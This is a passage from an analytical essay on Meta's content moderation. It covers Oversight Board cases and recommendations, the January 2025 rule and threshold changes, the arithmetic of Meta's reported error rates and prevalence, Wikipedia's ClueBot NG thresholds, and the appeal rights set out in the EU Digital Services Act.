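In November 2024, Meta began detecting the dialect of Arabic posts and sending them to the reviewers most likely to understand it. Meta (2025) expects this to reduce errors but gives no before-and-after figures. In the same update, Meta counts 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented, including four that it says it was already carrying out before the review.

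Meta decided not to follow BSR's recommendation to track hate speech by the group it attacks, citing limited resources and other priorities. BSR had proposed this partly because Meta could not tell whether antisemitic posts had increased in May 2021. Meta's overall figure for hate speech might not reveal such an increase, because attacks on Jews or on Arabs could double while attacks on other groups fell.

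The Oversight Board has repeatedly asked Meta to publish error rates by language or country. In its opinion on "shaheed", the Board pointed out that Meta tested accuracy across the whole dangerous organisations policy, so it could score well overall and still make poor decisions about that one word. Meta replied that it had begun to measure separate types of violation within the policy but did not expect to share results by language or region.

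The Board also asked Meta for figures on account restrictions by country. By the end of 2025, Meta was responding by pointing to its reports under the EU's Digital Services Act. Those reports cover EU member states, so they can't show how Meta treats users in Israel or the Palestinian territories. Meta's published precision for Facebook in the first half of 2026 was about 91%, the same as for the invented platform, which was wrong about half the posts it removed in one dialect. Outsiders would need separate figures by language and dialect to tell whether Facebook has a similar error rate in any dialect, or to test Meta's claims about language coverage as it replaces human reviewers with AI.

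## The Oversight Board, which changes rules by way of single cases

Meta could decline to publish error rates by language because the Oversight Board had only recommended it. The Board can order Meta to restore a post or take it down, but not to change a rule, retrain a classifier or disclose a figure.

Facebook announced the Board in 2018, after years of public anger over hate speech, misinformation and arbitrary removals. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a report on its first five years, describes a view inside the company that executives should not make such important decisions alone. Meta funds the Board's work until 2027 through an irrevocable trust, so the company can't take back committed money over a ruling it dislikes.

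Users can ask the Board to hear a case once they have exhausted Meta's own appeals. A five-member panel prepares each full decision, which a majority of the Board must approve. Meta must then carry out the ruling on that post and assess whether it can do the same for identical posts in a similar context. Anything else the Board proposes is a recommendation, which Meta must respond to publicly within 60 days but may reject. The Board also advises on broad policies, as in its opinion on "shaheed".

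In 2023 the Board received 398,597 appeals and issued 53 decisions, or about one for every 7,500 appeals, according to Gadgetblog's *Meta's Oversight Board made just 53 decisions in 2023*. Its binding decisions therefore directly help almost none of the people who appeal, but its recommendations can reach far more people. In an early opinion on posts that reveal home addresses, the Board urged Meta to find milder penalties. Since early 2025, users who commit a first, less serious violation have been able to complete a short lesson instead of taking a strike. In three months nearly 3 million people started the lesson, and more than 80% of them finished it.

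A ruling on one post can also change a rule. During the Iranian protests of 2022, Meta removed posts with the slogan "marg bar Khamenei", which can mean "death to Khamenei" but which protesters meant as "down with Khamenei". After the Board's decision, Meta allowed the slogan, and the number of Instagram posts containing it rose by 29% across the same pages, groups and accounts.

### What 80% counts

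Meta says it has "committed to implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. That is about 261 recommendations, including those Meta is only studying. On its *Oversight Board recommendations* page, Meta defines "assessing feasibility" as a separate response from implementing a recommendation in full or in part. In June 2025, for example, Meta said it was assessing whether people who are bullied could choose other accounts to report the abuse for them. It was still assessing this when it updated the page a year later.

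Meta also marks some recommendations as complete after carrying out only part of them. The Board had asked it to give researchers who had used CrowdTangle, an older tool for following public posts, access to its Content Library within three weeks. The Board would have counted this as done when Meta supplied a list of these users and showed how long each had waited. Meta built a new application portal, refused to share the list on privacy grounds and marked the recommendation complete.

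The Board tracks its own recommendations and gives one its top rating only when published information shows that Meta did what the Board asked. By 2025 the Board had made 317 recommendations. The first three counts in the table below are the Board's published figures, and the last row is the remainder.

| Board's rating | Recommendations | Share of 317 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Published information shows implementation | 60 | 19% |
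| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| All other ratings | 121 | 38% |

By this measure, about a third of the recommendations had public proof of at least partial implementation, up from 75 of 266 (28%) in May 2024.

The Board is less strict in its publicity. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* gives a figure of 74%, covering recommendations that Meta has implemented, is working on, or describes as work it already does. The five-year report then gives 75% simply as the share Meta has implemented. The Board and Meta both look better when this number is high, and the tracker is the better guide to what Meta has done.

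All of these counts include each recommendation as one, however much it matters. In its breast cancer decision, the Board asked Meta to correct the wording of Instagram's guidelines and to let users appeal to a person when software removed their posts for nudity. Meta corrected the wording, and the Board gave it the tracker's highest rating for that, but Meta declined to offer the human appeals.

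### Breast cancer posts

In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink picture for a national breast cancer campaign. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples. Facebook's rules generally banned such images but explicitly allowed them for breast cancer awareness. A classifier removed the picture anyway because it did not recognise the Portuguese words for "Breast Cancer" on the image.

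According to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, Facebook learned of the mistake only when the Board selected the case. It restored the post in December, well after the campaign had ended, and then argued that the Board should drop the case because the company and the user no longer disagreed. If the Board had accepted this, Facebook could have avoided a ruling on any embarrassing mistake by correcting it as soon as the Board took an interest. The Board replied that the disagreement had to exist only when the user's last appeal to Facebook failed.

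Facebook also told the Board that it did not matter whether software or a person had made the decision, and asked it to consider only the outcome. The company wanted a judgment on a single post, but the Board wanted to examine the system, even though it exists to hear single cases. It recommended that Facebook improve its detection of text in images, tell users when software had removed their posts, and offer human review of appeals. The Board also used this case about one picture to recommend a continuous internal audit of a representative sample of automated removals, which is the random sampling that supporters of the systems view want.

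Meta improved the text detection in July 2021. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that between 25 February and 27 March 2023 the change sent an additional 2,500 posts to human reviewers that software would previously have removed. Meta also gave the Board a figure of 1,000 posts for 21 March to 18 April. The periods overlap by a week, and the daily average in the first is more than twice that in the second. Neither period includes October, when most of the campaign posts appear. Both figures count posts that reached a reviewer and don't show how many the reviewers left up.

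The fix worked only in part. The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) covers 15 more posts, from users in 11 countries, that Meta wrongly removed during the autumn 2024 campaign. Some were drawings that explained how to check for symptoms, and others showed mastectomy scars with tattooed nipples. All the users had appealed to Meta and lost, but Meta restored all 15 posts after the Board pointed them out.

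The recommended audit would have shown how common such mistakes were. But the Board found that Meta had never addressed this recommendation, because it had treated it as part of its answer about text detection. Meta said that human reviewers already handled most appeals, except when it was short of capacity. The Board thought the 15 cases showed why both the audit and human review of appeals were needed.

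### One cartoon and 215 appeals

The Colombian cartoon case shows how a safeguard can detect a mistake without anyone correcting it. The cartoon imitated the national police crest but showed officers beating a person on the ground, with the motto "Baton and Kick". A user posted it as a comment in September 2020, and Meta removed it 16 months later, when it had three views, because it matched an image that a reviewer had put in a bank for criminal organisations. Matching banks can search old posts as well as new ones, so one wrong entry can remove years of harmless material.

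Two reviewers were supposed to agree before an image entered this bank. Either both made the same mistake or the safeguard failed. When the user appealed, Meta kept the post down but now said the cartoon broke its rule against violence and incitement. Meta later accepted that both decisions were wrong.

Most other users won their appeals, with 210 of 215 succeeding according to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). These successes triggered an automatic alert to Meta's engineers at around the time the software removed this user's post. A month later the image was still in the bank, and the Board could not establish whether the engineers had told anyone with the authority to remove it. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, tracing had failed, because the engineers knew something was wrong but it is unclear who was responsible for acting on it.

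The Board learned of the fault almost by luck, since only users who lose at Meta can go to the Board, and at most five of the 215 could have brought this case. If Meta's reviewers had decided every appeal correctly, no one could have taken the cartoon to the Board, and software would have kept deleting new copies until someone at Meta acted on the alert. A company that handles individual appeals better therefore makes its outside reviewer less likely to hear about a fault that keeps causing them.

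Once the Board took the case, Meta reversed all the remaining removals and the related penalties. The Board recommended that a high rate of successful appeals should trigger a review of the banked image, with a time limit. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes early tests of a "hygiene sweep", which would use appeals to find the common cause of a group of mistakes. Meta later set up a team to manage the banks and introduced a "spike" detector that looks for large numbers of wrongful matches. This is close to the aggregated claim that Douek proposed, except that Meta runs it internally.

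Meta didn't automatically apply the lesson to similar tools. It also keeps a list of symbols linked to banned organisations, and the Board asked for the same kind of spike detection for that list. Meta replied in August 2025 that it was assessing whether this was feasible, and had got no further by June 2026.

### Reports that no person read

Users can also ask the Board to have a post removed. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a short video, apparently made with AI, of a Labour councillor in Scotland. It showed her saying that refugees were welcome even if they raped local women. The video and the album it belonged to received more than 5,000 views.

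The councillor and another person reported the video as bullying and harassment, but Meta's systems did not give it enough priority for human review. Both appealed, and again nobody reviewed it. The other person then appealed to the Board, according to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, published in September 2026.

A human reviewer might not have removed the video. When the Board brought it to Meta's attention, people at the company considered it and decided that it broke no rule and needed no AI label. In their view, it accused only some refugees of rape. A majority of the Board read it as accusing refugees as a group, which Meta's rule on hateful conduct forbids, and ordered its removal. A minority thought the real target was the councillor's supposed opinions, and wanted a higher bar for removing political speech.

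The first problem was that the ranking of reports kept the video away from reviewers, and the second was that Meta and the Board disagreed about what the rule meant. Sending more reports to reviewers would have solved only the first. The Board's recommendations concerned a third matter, Meta's labels for manipulated media, which a majority of the Board thought too narrow and too rarely used. The Board had already asked Meta to apply its "high risk" labels much more often, and Meta had replied in May 2026 that it was assessing whether this was feasible.

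The decision may help other people whose faces appear in such videos, but it does little about the queue. One case can't show whether the ranking was badly designed or this video simply ranked below more dangerous posts. To find out, Meta would have to sample reports that closed without review and have people check how many concerned real violations.

### Extra review for prominent users

Under a programme called cross-check, Meta gave additional reviews to posts by influential accounts, and to posts that had gone viral, before deciding whether to remove them. Meta wanted to avoid wrongly removing content from high-profile people, or from those likely to report a mistake to the press or to its executives. A whistleblower at Facebook revealed the programme, and the Board then examined it at length.

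Checking some posts twice can be justified, because a mistaken removal does more damage when it silences a news outlet with millions of readers than when it affects a comment with three views. The second check raises precision, but violating posts stay up until it is done. Robertson (2022), in *Meta Oversight Board demands changes to 'cross-check' program that protected Donald Trump*, described the programme as an attempt to reduce the "perception of censorship" and said it amounted to special treatment for big accounts. A company that mainly wants to avoid bad publicity will protect the users who can cause it, whether or not their posts matter most to the public.

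The Board found that posts Meta had already identified as violations stayed up for days during the extra reviews. With a backlog, the wait could last weeks or months. Posts usually spread fastest soon after they appear, so removing a credible threat or an intimate picture shared without consent prevents little of the harm if it happens late. Meta admitted to the Board that "a lack of governance" had let some users escape penalties altogether.

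The Board made 32 recommendations on cross-check. It wanted faster decisions, clear criteria for who received extra review, and more openness about how the programme worked. Meta worked through the backlog and changed how it drew up, audited and monitored the list of eligible users. It told the Board that, for 90% of the review tasks created in the first half of 2023, resolution time was 96% lower than in the previous six months.

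This is the clearest improvement in the Board's record, though Meta supplied the figure. The figure also leaves out one task in ten. If these were the slowest tasks, they could include the long delays that had worried the Board.

Since then the Board has argued for adding people to the programme as well as controlling it. Meta now runs two kinds of secondary review, one that ranks posts and one for listed accounts. The Board asked Meta to enrol journalists in countries that repress the press, even if they had too few followers to qualify. Meta partly agreed in January 2026.

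The issue returned that autumn, when Meta removed the Instagram account of "No Kings", a protest movement against Donald Trump, shortly before the US midterm elections. Combs (2026) reported in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* that Meta blamed technical glitches. The Oversight Board (2026) said Meta's mistake-prevention systems should have caught the error and asked why the movement's accounts were not in cross-check. It also criticised Meta for restricting the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, under its fraud rules during an election, without sending the matter to expert reviewers.

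The Board has been consistent, because it always objected to how Meta chose people for the cross-check list and to the delays. But a list works only if someone thinks of the right names in advance, and a protest movement can become important within weeks. A small group that nobody has listed still depends on the ordinary system, so improving cross-check does not remove the need to reduce mistakes in that system.

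### What reaches the Board

The Board can usually see a fault only after a user notices it, appeals to Meta, loses and then appeals to the Board. Early on, these users were concentrated in rich countries. *Facebook oversight board cross check moderation transparency report* (2021) records about 524,000 requests between October 2020 and June 2021, roughly 46% of them from the United States and Canada. The Board suspected that people in Asia, sub-Saharan Africa and the Middle East had more problems with Facebook than these numbers reflected.

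Choosing cases carefully helps, but the numbers are still daunting. If the Board picked *n* cases at random, and a fault lay behind a share *s* of the appeals it received, the chance that at least one of its cases would involve the fault is

1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If a fault were behind one appeal in a thousand, it would have led to nearly 400 appeals in 2023, but 53 decisions on randomly chosen appeals would have only about a 5% chance of including one of them. The Board is much more likely to find a fault when its staff notice many similar complaints, or when journalists and whistleblowers tell it where to look, as happened with cross-check.

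After it chooses a case, the Board relies on Meta for the facts. In the cartoon case, Meta answered 24 of the Board's 26 questions fully and two partially. The partial answers concerned technical details of messages to the user and, more importantly, how Meta measured errors in its matching banks. Meta calculated how many copies of the cartoon it had removed but barred the Board from publishing the number, saying that the number did not accurately reflect the quality of the banks. The public knows that 215 people appealed, but not how many people had a post removed.

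Other delays were more mundane. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board says the company's rules are (slowly) changing* reports that the Board waited eight months for access to CrowdTangle. It also published some decisions late because it was negotiating with Meta over which confidential facts it could include. In its five-year report, the Board concedes that it never gets as much access or influence as it would like.

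The Board has had more success getting Meta to repair particular tools than to publish measurements of how well they work. Meta improved the text detection, fixed the matching bank and sped up cross-check, but it didn't engage with the proposed audit of automated removals. After Meta wrongly removed posts from both sides of the American debate on abortion, the Board asked for the data Meta uses to judge the accuracy of its rule on violence and incitement. Meta did not provide it. Meta has more reason to make repairs, which it can announce, than to publish error rates that its critics could use every quarter. It did begin to publish its overall precision in late 2025, which is a real advance despite the limits of an overall figure.

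The Board's work on elections has followed the same course. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board asked Meta to develop a way to measure its efforts to protect elections and to publish the results. In June 2025, Meta confirmed that it had adopted an eight-part framework, which the Board welcomed but had not yet seen in use. In its October 2026 statement on "No Kings" and Lula, the Board said that Meta still published counts of its activity, such as the number of accounts removed, but no measure of whether its enforcement worked.

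## Meta's change of rules and thresholds in January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced in a video that Meta would change its hate speech rules, thresholds for automatic removal and handling of false claims. Hendrix (2025) transcribed the video in *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*. Zuckerberg said there had been "too many mistakes and too much censorship", and that recent elections felt like a turning point in favour of free speech.

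Until then, Meta's software had scanned for violations of every kind. Zuckerberg said it would now focus on illegal content and severe violations, and would require much higher confidence before removing anything. Meta would act on lesser violations only after someone reported a post. Zuckerberg described this as a trade-off: Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but also remove fewer innocent people's posts and accounts.

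Software with a higher threshold still removes the clearest violations, but if Meta waits for reports, even an obvious violation can stay up when nobody reports it. Relying on reports works reasonably well for an insult under a newspaper's post, which many people will see and some will dislike. It works badly in the private groups Douek described, whose members have no reason to report one another.

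Meta also rewrote its hate speech policy and renamed it Hateful Conduct. In *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, Schneider (2025) compared the two versions for Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes to online services' terms. Meta had dropped its bans on comparing groups of people to filth, disease or criminals, and on describing women as household objects. It now allowed "allegations of mental illness or abnormality" based on gender or sexual orientation, citing political and religious debate. Users could also argue on religious grounds for keeping gay people out of teaching, the police and the armed forces. Axios' *Meta's new policies open gate to hate* (2025) reported that these changes troubled some experts more than the end of fact-checking, which got more attention.

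Joel Kaplan, Meta's new head of global affairs, defended the new rules on Fox News. He said people should be able to say on Facebook whatever they could say on television or on the floor of Congress.

One can support the higher thresholds without supporting the narrower rules, which is roughly what the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, did. EFF (2025) welcomed Meta's recognition that automated flagging had caused all sorts of mistakes, then added an update calling the changes to the hateful conduct policy concerning.

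Zuckerberg also ended Meta's use of outside fact-checkers in the United States. Users would instead write notes on misleading posts, and a note would appear only if people who usually disagreed rated it correct. Meta's later figures on wrongful removals can't show whether these notes work as well as fact-checks did, because a note adds information to a post without removing it.

### Six weeks and a dozen people

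Zuckerberg decided to make the changes after visiting Donald Trump, then president-elect, over Thanksgiving in 2024. Deccan Herald's *Inside Mark Zuckerberg's sprint to remake Meta for the Trump era*, a syndicated New York Times article, describes what followed as a "closely held six-week sprint". Zuckerberg worked with no more than a dozen advisers, including Kaplan, and insisted on no leaks. Meta normally takes months to change such rules and invites comments from employees and outside groups. This time, most of the policy staff who would usually comment had no chance to. Platformer's *Meta goes mask-off* adds that Meta usually also talks to groups that a change might harm.

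Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports a longer timescale, with almost all of the moves in preparation for months and some considered by Zuckerberg for years. The two accounts are compatible because Axios also counted moves such as new board members and the end of Meta's diversity programmes, and because an executive can consider a change for years before anyone drafts it. Zuckerberg denied making the changes to appease Trump, but said that the election had influenced his thinking.

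The four years Meta took to replace its "shaheed" rule showed that changing a rule can take too long, but staff first tested the new guidance on real posts. In January 2025, two employees who had read the new training materials called some of them confusing and contradictory. They said that under one passage, reviewers had to remove "white people have mental illness" but allow "gay people have mental illness". The new exception seems to produce that result, since it covers sexual orientation but not race. After The Intercept published excerpts, Meta restricted access to the materials even inside the company.

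Responsibility for the change is unusually easy to trace. Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he now had "a much greater command" of what the policy should be, and Kaplan told Fox News that there was no question that what happened at Meta came from Zuckerberg. Tracing responsibility also requires that the person responsible understand the system's likely effects, and the evidence that Zuckerberg did is mixed. He acknowledged that Meta would miss more violations, but he did not say how many more or who would be likely to suffer from them, and he had bypassed people who might have told him.

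The Oversight Board responded in April 2025, when it published decisions in 11 cases. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, the Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and for not saying publicly whether it had first examined their effects on human rights. The Board did not object to looser rules as such, and a majority agreed with Meta that two videos criticising transgender people's access to women's bathrooms and sports should stay up.

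Among the 17 recommendations that came with the decisions, the Board asked Meta to assess how the new hateful conduct rules affected LGBTQ people, immigrants and countries outside the West, and to report every six months. It also asked whether less automated detection would do more damage in countries at war or in crisis. It had reason to worry, because in three of the cases Meta had left up posts that advocated violence against Muslims and immigrants during the UK riots of summer 2024, when its software was still looking for every kind of violation. Meta designated the country a high-risk location only after users had published all three posts.

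### Meta's figures, report by report

Meta changed how it reported mistakes several times over the next 18 months. The table shows the reported figures alongside the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook, the problem area that changed most.

| Period | Mistakes, as Meta reported them | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views |
|---|---|---:|
| Late 2024 | 10–20% of daily removals (December) | 0.06–0.07% |
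| First quarter of 2025 | US mistakes down by half since late 2024 | about 0.09% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | US mistakes down by more than 75% | rose |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Precision above 90% on Facebook, above 87% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Steady, apart from a bug | 0.15–0.16% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Precision about 91% on Facebook, 92% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% |

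In December 2024 Meta was removing millions of items a day, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). It estimated that one or two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes, not counting its actions against large spam attacks. To reduce the mistakes, staff audited the automated systems and turned off those that made too many. They gave other classifiers more signals, raised thresholds, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. Meta reported that it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%, measured weekly.

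These percentages describe a fall in the number of mistakes, and a company can achieve that by removing less. If *N* is the number of removals and *p* is precision, then

mistakes = *N* × (1 − *p*).

If *N* halves and *p* stays the same, mistakes halve too. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that worldwide spam removals on Facebook fell from 730 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 366 million in the first quarter of 2025. Facebook acted on 3.4 million items of hateful content, its lowest figure since 2018. Engadget adds that Meta did not explain how it had calculated the 50% reduction in mistakes. SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Beirut, argued that mistakes had fallen partly because Meta was looking for fewer violations.

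Fewer removals could entirely explain the first reduction, but are less likely to fully explain the second. Suppose Meta used to remove 100 American posts in a given period, 15 of them wrongly. If it removed 50 with the same accuracy, it would make 7.5 mistakes. To cut mistakes by 75%, to 3.75, it would also have to halve the share of removals that were wrong, from 15% to 7.5%. That would be a precision of 92.5%, close to what Meta later reported worldwide, so a combination of fewer and more accurate removals is plausible. Meta could show whether this is right by publishing the number of American removals behind its percentages.

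From the third quarter of 2025, Meta published worldwide precision, the share of removals that were correct, which doesn't improve merely because a company removes less of everything. At the end of the first half of 2026, Meta reported precision of about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram. Over three quarters, the share of removals that were wrong had fallen from about 13% to 8% on Instagram, but only from about 10% to 9% on Facebook.

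### One removal in ten or one post in a thousand

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives two error rates that seem to conflict. Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything users produced, and yet about one removal in ten was wrong. Both figures describe the same mistakes. The first divides them by all content, and the second divides them by the content that Meta removed. If *q* is the share of all content that Meta removes, and *e* is again the share of removals that were wrong, then

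share of all content wrongly removed = *q* × *e*.

Meta removed less than 1% of content, and a tenth of 1% is 0.1%.

Nightingale reports more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram for the quarter in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, an article for the conservative site The Post Millennial. Meta's announcement contains the percentages but not these counts. Dividing each count by the share of removals that were wrong gives an estimate of total removals.

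| Third quarter of 2025 | Facebook | Instagram | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrongful removals, as Nightingale reported them | 36.5 million | 16.2 million | 52.7 million |
| Share of removals that were wrong | 10% | 13% | about 11% |
| Total removals, derived | 365 million | 125 million | 490 million |

The counts fit Meta's percentages. Meta said users had produced "hundreds of billions" of items in the quarter. If that means 200 billion, Meta removed about a quarter of 1% of them and wrongly removed about one in 3,800, which is well within its claim of less than one in 1,000. Meta wrongly removed an average of about 570,000 items a day.

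The share of removals that were wrong is more useful to a user whose post Meta has removed. Knowing nothing else about the post, that user could estimate about a one in ten chance that the removal was a mistake.

The derived totals are rough. Meta gave precision only as "more than" 90% and 87%, and higher precision would mean more removals for the same number of mistakes. Meta also says its measure covers only the majority of its enforcement actions. This may be why the derived total for Facebook, 365 million, is no larger than the number of spam removals alone two quarters earlier.

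Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that staff count mistakes separately for each type of harm and then add them up. Counting separately makes sense because Facebook removes hundreds of millions of spam items a quarter but fewer than 10 million items for violence and incitement. If half of 10 million violence removals were wrong and 92% of the other 355 million removals were correct, overall precision would still be about 91%. Anyone worried about political speech would therefore want the separate figures.

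A quarterly average can also hide a short failure. Meta reported in March 2026 that its rate of mistakes had stayed consistent in the last quarter of 2025, except that a bug had more than doubled false positives for "a very brief period". It did not say how long the bug lasted or which posts it affected. At the third quarter's rate, doubling the mistakes would add about 570,000 wrongful removals in a day, or about 4 million in a week. Even a full week of doubled mistakes would lower the quarter's precision by less than one percentage point.

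### Fewer mistakes by definition

Staff measure precision against the current rules, so a company can raise it by changing the rules. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts under a broad hate speech rule. 600 of them look like severe attacks, and 5% of those removals are wrong. The other 400 look like insulting generalisations, which are harder to judge, and 30% of those removals are wrong. The company then decides to allow insulting generalisations.

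| | Removals | Wrongful removals | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Broad rule | 1,000 | 150 | 85% |
| Narrow rule, software updated | 600 | 30 | 95% |
| Narrow rule, software not updated | 1,000 | 430 | 57% |

Mistakes fall by 80%, although the software is no better at recognising a severe attack. The platform now leaves up the 280 generalisations it used to remove correctly. They don't count as missed violations because they no longer break a rule, so measured prevalence also falls.

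The last row shows that narrower rules do not automatically improve the figures. If engineers leave the old classifier running, it keeps removing insulting generalisations, and each removal is now a mistake. A company has to change its rules and its software together, which is harder to do in six weeks than changing the rules alone.

This isn't necessarily dishonest. Zuckerberg's complaint was partly that the old rules forbade things people ought to be able to say. If he was right, removing such a post was a mistake in the ordinary sense even when a reviewer had followed the rule exactly, as with the napalm photograph, and narrowing the rule prevented mistakes. People who think the old rule was right will see the same change as 280 failures to protect someone, and precision can't settle that disagreement. Meta could make the change visible by having staff label the same sample of posts under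 both the old and new rules.

Precision also leaves out the violations that Meta doesn't remove. A platform that removed only the ten most blatant violations each day would have high precision. The measure also counts every removal equally, so wrongly deleting a joke lowers it as much as wrongly deleting a witness's video of a killing.

### What users saw after the change

Meta has responded to worries about missed violations by saying that the prevalence of violating content "remained consistent across most problem areas". The main exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook. Content of this kind that broke Meta's rules received 6 or 7 of every 10,000 views in late 2024 and 20 or 21 by the second quarter of 2026, about three times as many.

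Meta gave a different explanation for almost every change in prevalence. It attributed the increase in early 2025 to more sharing of such content and to its work on reducing mistakes. It attributed the next increase only to its changes to reduce mistakes, and said it had since taken measures to limit the effect, including better guidance on enforcement. In the third quarter it mostly blamed changes in reviewer training and workflow, which affected how staff labelled the samples. Prevalence then fell after engineers adjusted the software that searches for violations, and rose again in 2026, which Meta attributed to "real world events".

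The labelling changed during that period, so nobody can say how much of the threefold rise was real. But Meta attributed the second-quarter increase to its own changes, and it had no obvious reason to do so unless it believed they were responsible. This is good evidence that the trade-off Zuckerberg predicted occurred, at least for violent content.

Other categories changed less. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. The rate rose again in the third quarter, when the labelling changed. Adult nudity on Facebook fell in the first half of 2026, after Meta began using language models to find it.

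Social Media Today, a trade news site, reported that Meta's proactive detection of bullying had dropped by 20% over three quarters and concluded that users were seeing more of it. The drop doesn't show that by itself, because Meta had decided to wait for reports of lesser violations, so the share it found first was bound to fall whether or not people saw more bullying. Meta also kept hiding bullying from teenagers without waiting for a report, so an average across all users could understate how much adults saw.

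Outsiders reported a much larger change. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) described a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. Meta's prevalence figures can still be accurate, because Meta counts views of content that breaks its current rules, whereas an outside group can count comments that the old rules banned and the new ones allow. The study is weaker evidence that the new rules caused the increase, because a new American president took office and people argued fiercely about immigration in the same period, which could have produced more hateful comments under any rules.

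A better study would apply one fixed definition of hate to random samples of what people viewed before and after January 2025. Outsiders can't draw such samples without Meta's viewing records.

### ClueBot NG and a published error rate

Zuckerberg told the public which direction Meta's thresholds would move, but not their old or new values. Wikipedia's volunteers have been more open about theirs. They run ClueBot NG, a program that undoes vandalism on the English-language Wikipedia without human approval. It scores each new edit and, like Meta's classifiers, acts when the score is above a threshold.

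The operators first decide what share of good edits they are willing to reverse by mistake. They then run the program on edits that people have labelled but that weren't used to train it, and calculate the threshold that keeps mistakes within that limit. According to the bot's public Wikipedia page, the operators once allowed mistakes on 0.25% of good edits, and the bot caught about 55% of vandalism. They later lowered the limit to 0.1%, at which the bot catches about 40%.

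The next table assumes, for illustration, that 5% of a million edits are vandalism.

| Tolerated mistakes | Vandalism reversed | Good edits reversed | Vandalism missed | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25% of good edits | 27,500 | 2,375 | 22,500 | 92% |
| 0.1% of good edits | 20,000 | 950 | 30,000 | 95% |

The stricter limit spares 1,425 good edits but lets through another 7,500 acts of vandalism, about five for every good edit spared. Wikipedia can tolerate this because volunteers find much of what the bot misses. An editor who thinks too much vandalism gets through can argue for a different limit, knowing roughly what effect it would have.

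A tolerance of 0.1% is not safe on every platform. The hypothetical classifier had the same rate at its lower threshold, but more than half of its removals were wrong because violations were far rarer than vandalism is on Wikipedia. Whether a platform's tolerance is safe therefore also depends on how common violations are and what share of them the software catches.

Meta has a harder job than the bot's operators because it enforces dozens of rules in many languages, and its mistaken removals are harder to undo than the bot's mistaken edits, which any Wikipedia user can reverse from the page's history. Before it changes a threshold, Meta could still publish a limit for each major rule on the share of innocent posts it acts on by mistake, along with the share of violations it expects to miss. Knowing that limit wouldn't tell a spammer how Meta's classifier will score the next advertisement,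 which addresses a possible objection from Meta that publishing thresholds would help spammers evade them. Meta's precision reports now give only the resulting error rate, months later and for all the rules together.

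## The European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires both appeals and audits

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which took full effect in February 2024, requires the largest platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is in each official EU language, so Meta and its competitors no longer decide by themselves which error rates to publish. They must also pay outside auditors to check that they are following the law. Users are entitled to reasons for moderation decisions, an appeal and an independent second opinion. Douek doubted that individual appeals do much to improve a system, and Klonick feared that reformers would abandon them, but the Act requires them alongside audits.

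The strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, supervises these services. Companies that don't comply can be fined up to 6% of their global revenue, according to *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026), a briefing by the law firm RPC.

### What users can demand

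Article 17 of the Act (Council of the EU, 2022) requires a platform to send the affected user a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes a post, stops payments or suspends an account. The statement must identify the rule or law the platform relied on, give the facts behind the decision, and disclose whether software found the post or helped to judge it. In the hypothetical case of the bleeding protester, the photographer would learn which rule Meta had applied and that a classifier was involved, but not the photograph's score or the threshold.

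Under Article 20, the user then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, as does anyone who reported a post that the platform left up. The platform must decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, and not "solely on the basis of automated means".

This wording requires supervision of the complaints system, which is policy-level direction. It also bans fully automated decisions, which seems to require a person to take some part in every complaint, though the Act doesn't specify how large a part. Meta rejected the appeal over the Al-Shifa Hospital video without human review, which the Act would forbid. But the Act might allow a reviewer to approve a program's recommendations every few seconds, which would give the reviewer very little control.

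Users who are still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body under Article 21. National regulators certify these bodies, which must normally decide within 90 days and charge users nothing or a nominal fee. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses owes the platform nothing unless they clearly acted in bad faith.

Platforms must cooperate with dispute bodies in good faith, but these bodies can't impose a settlement, and users can still go to court. The bodies can hear thousands of disputes, far more than the few dozen cases the Oversight Board hears each year, though the Board can bind Meta on the posts it reviews.

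### What companies must examine

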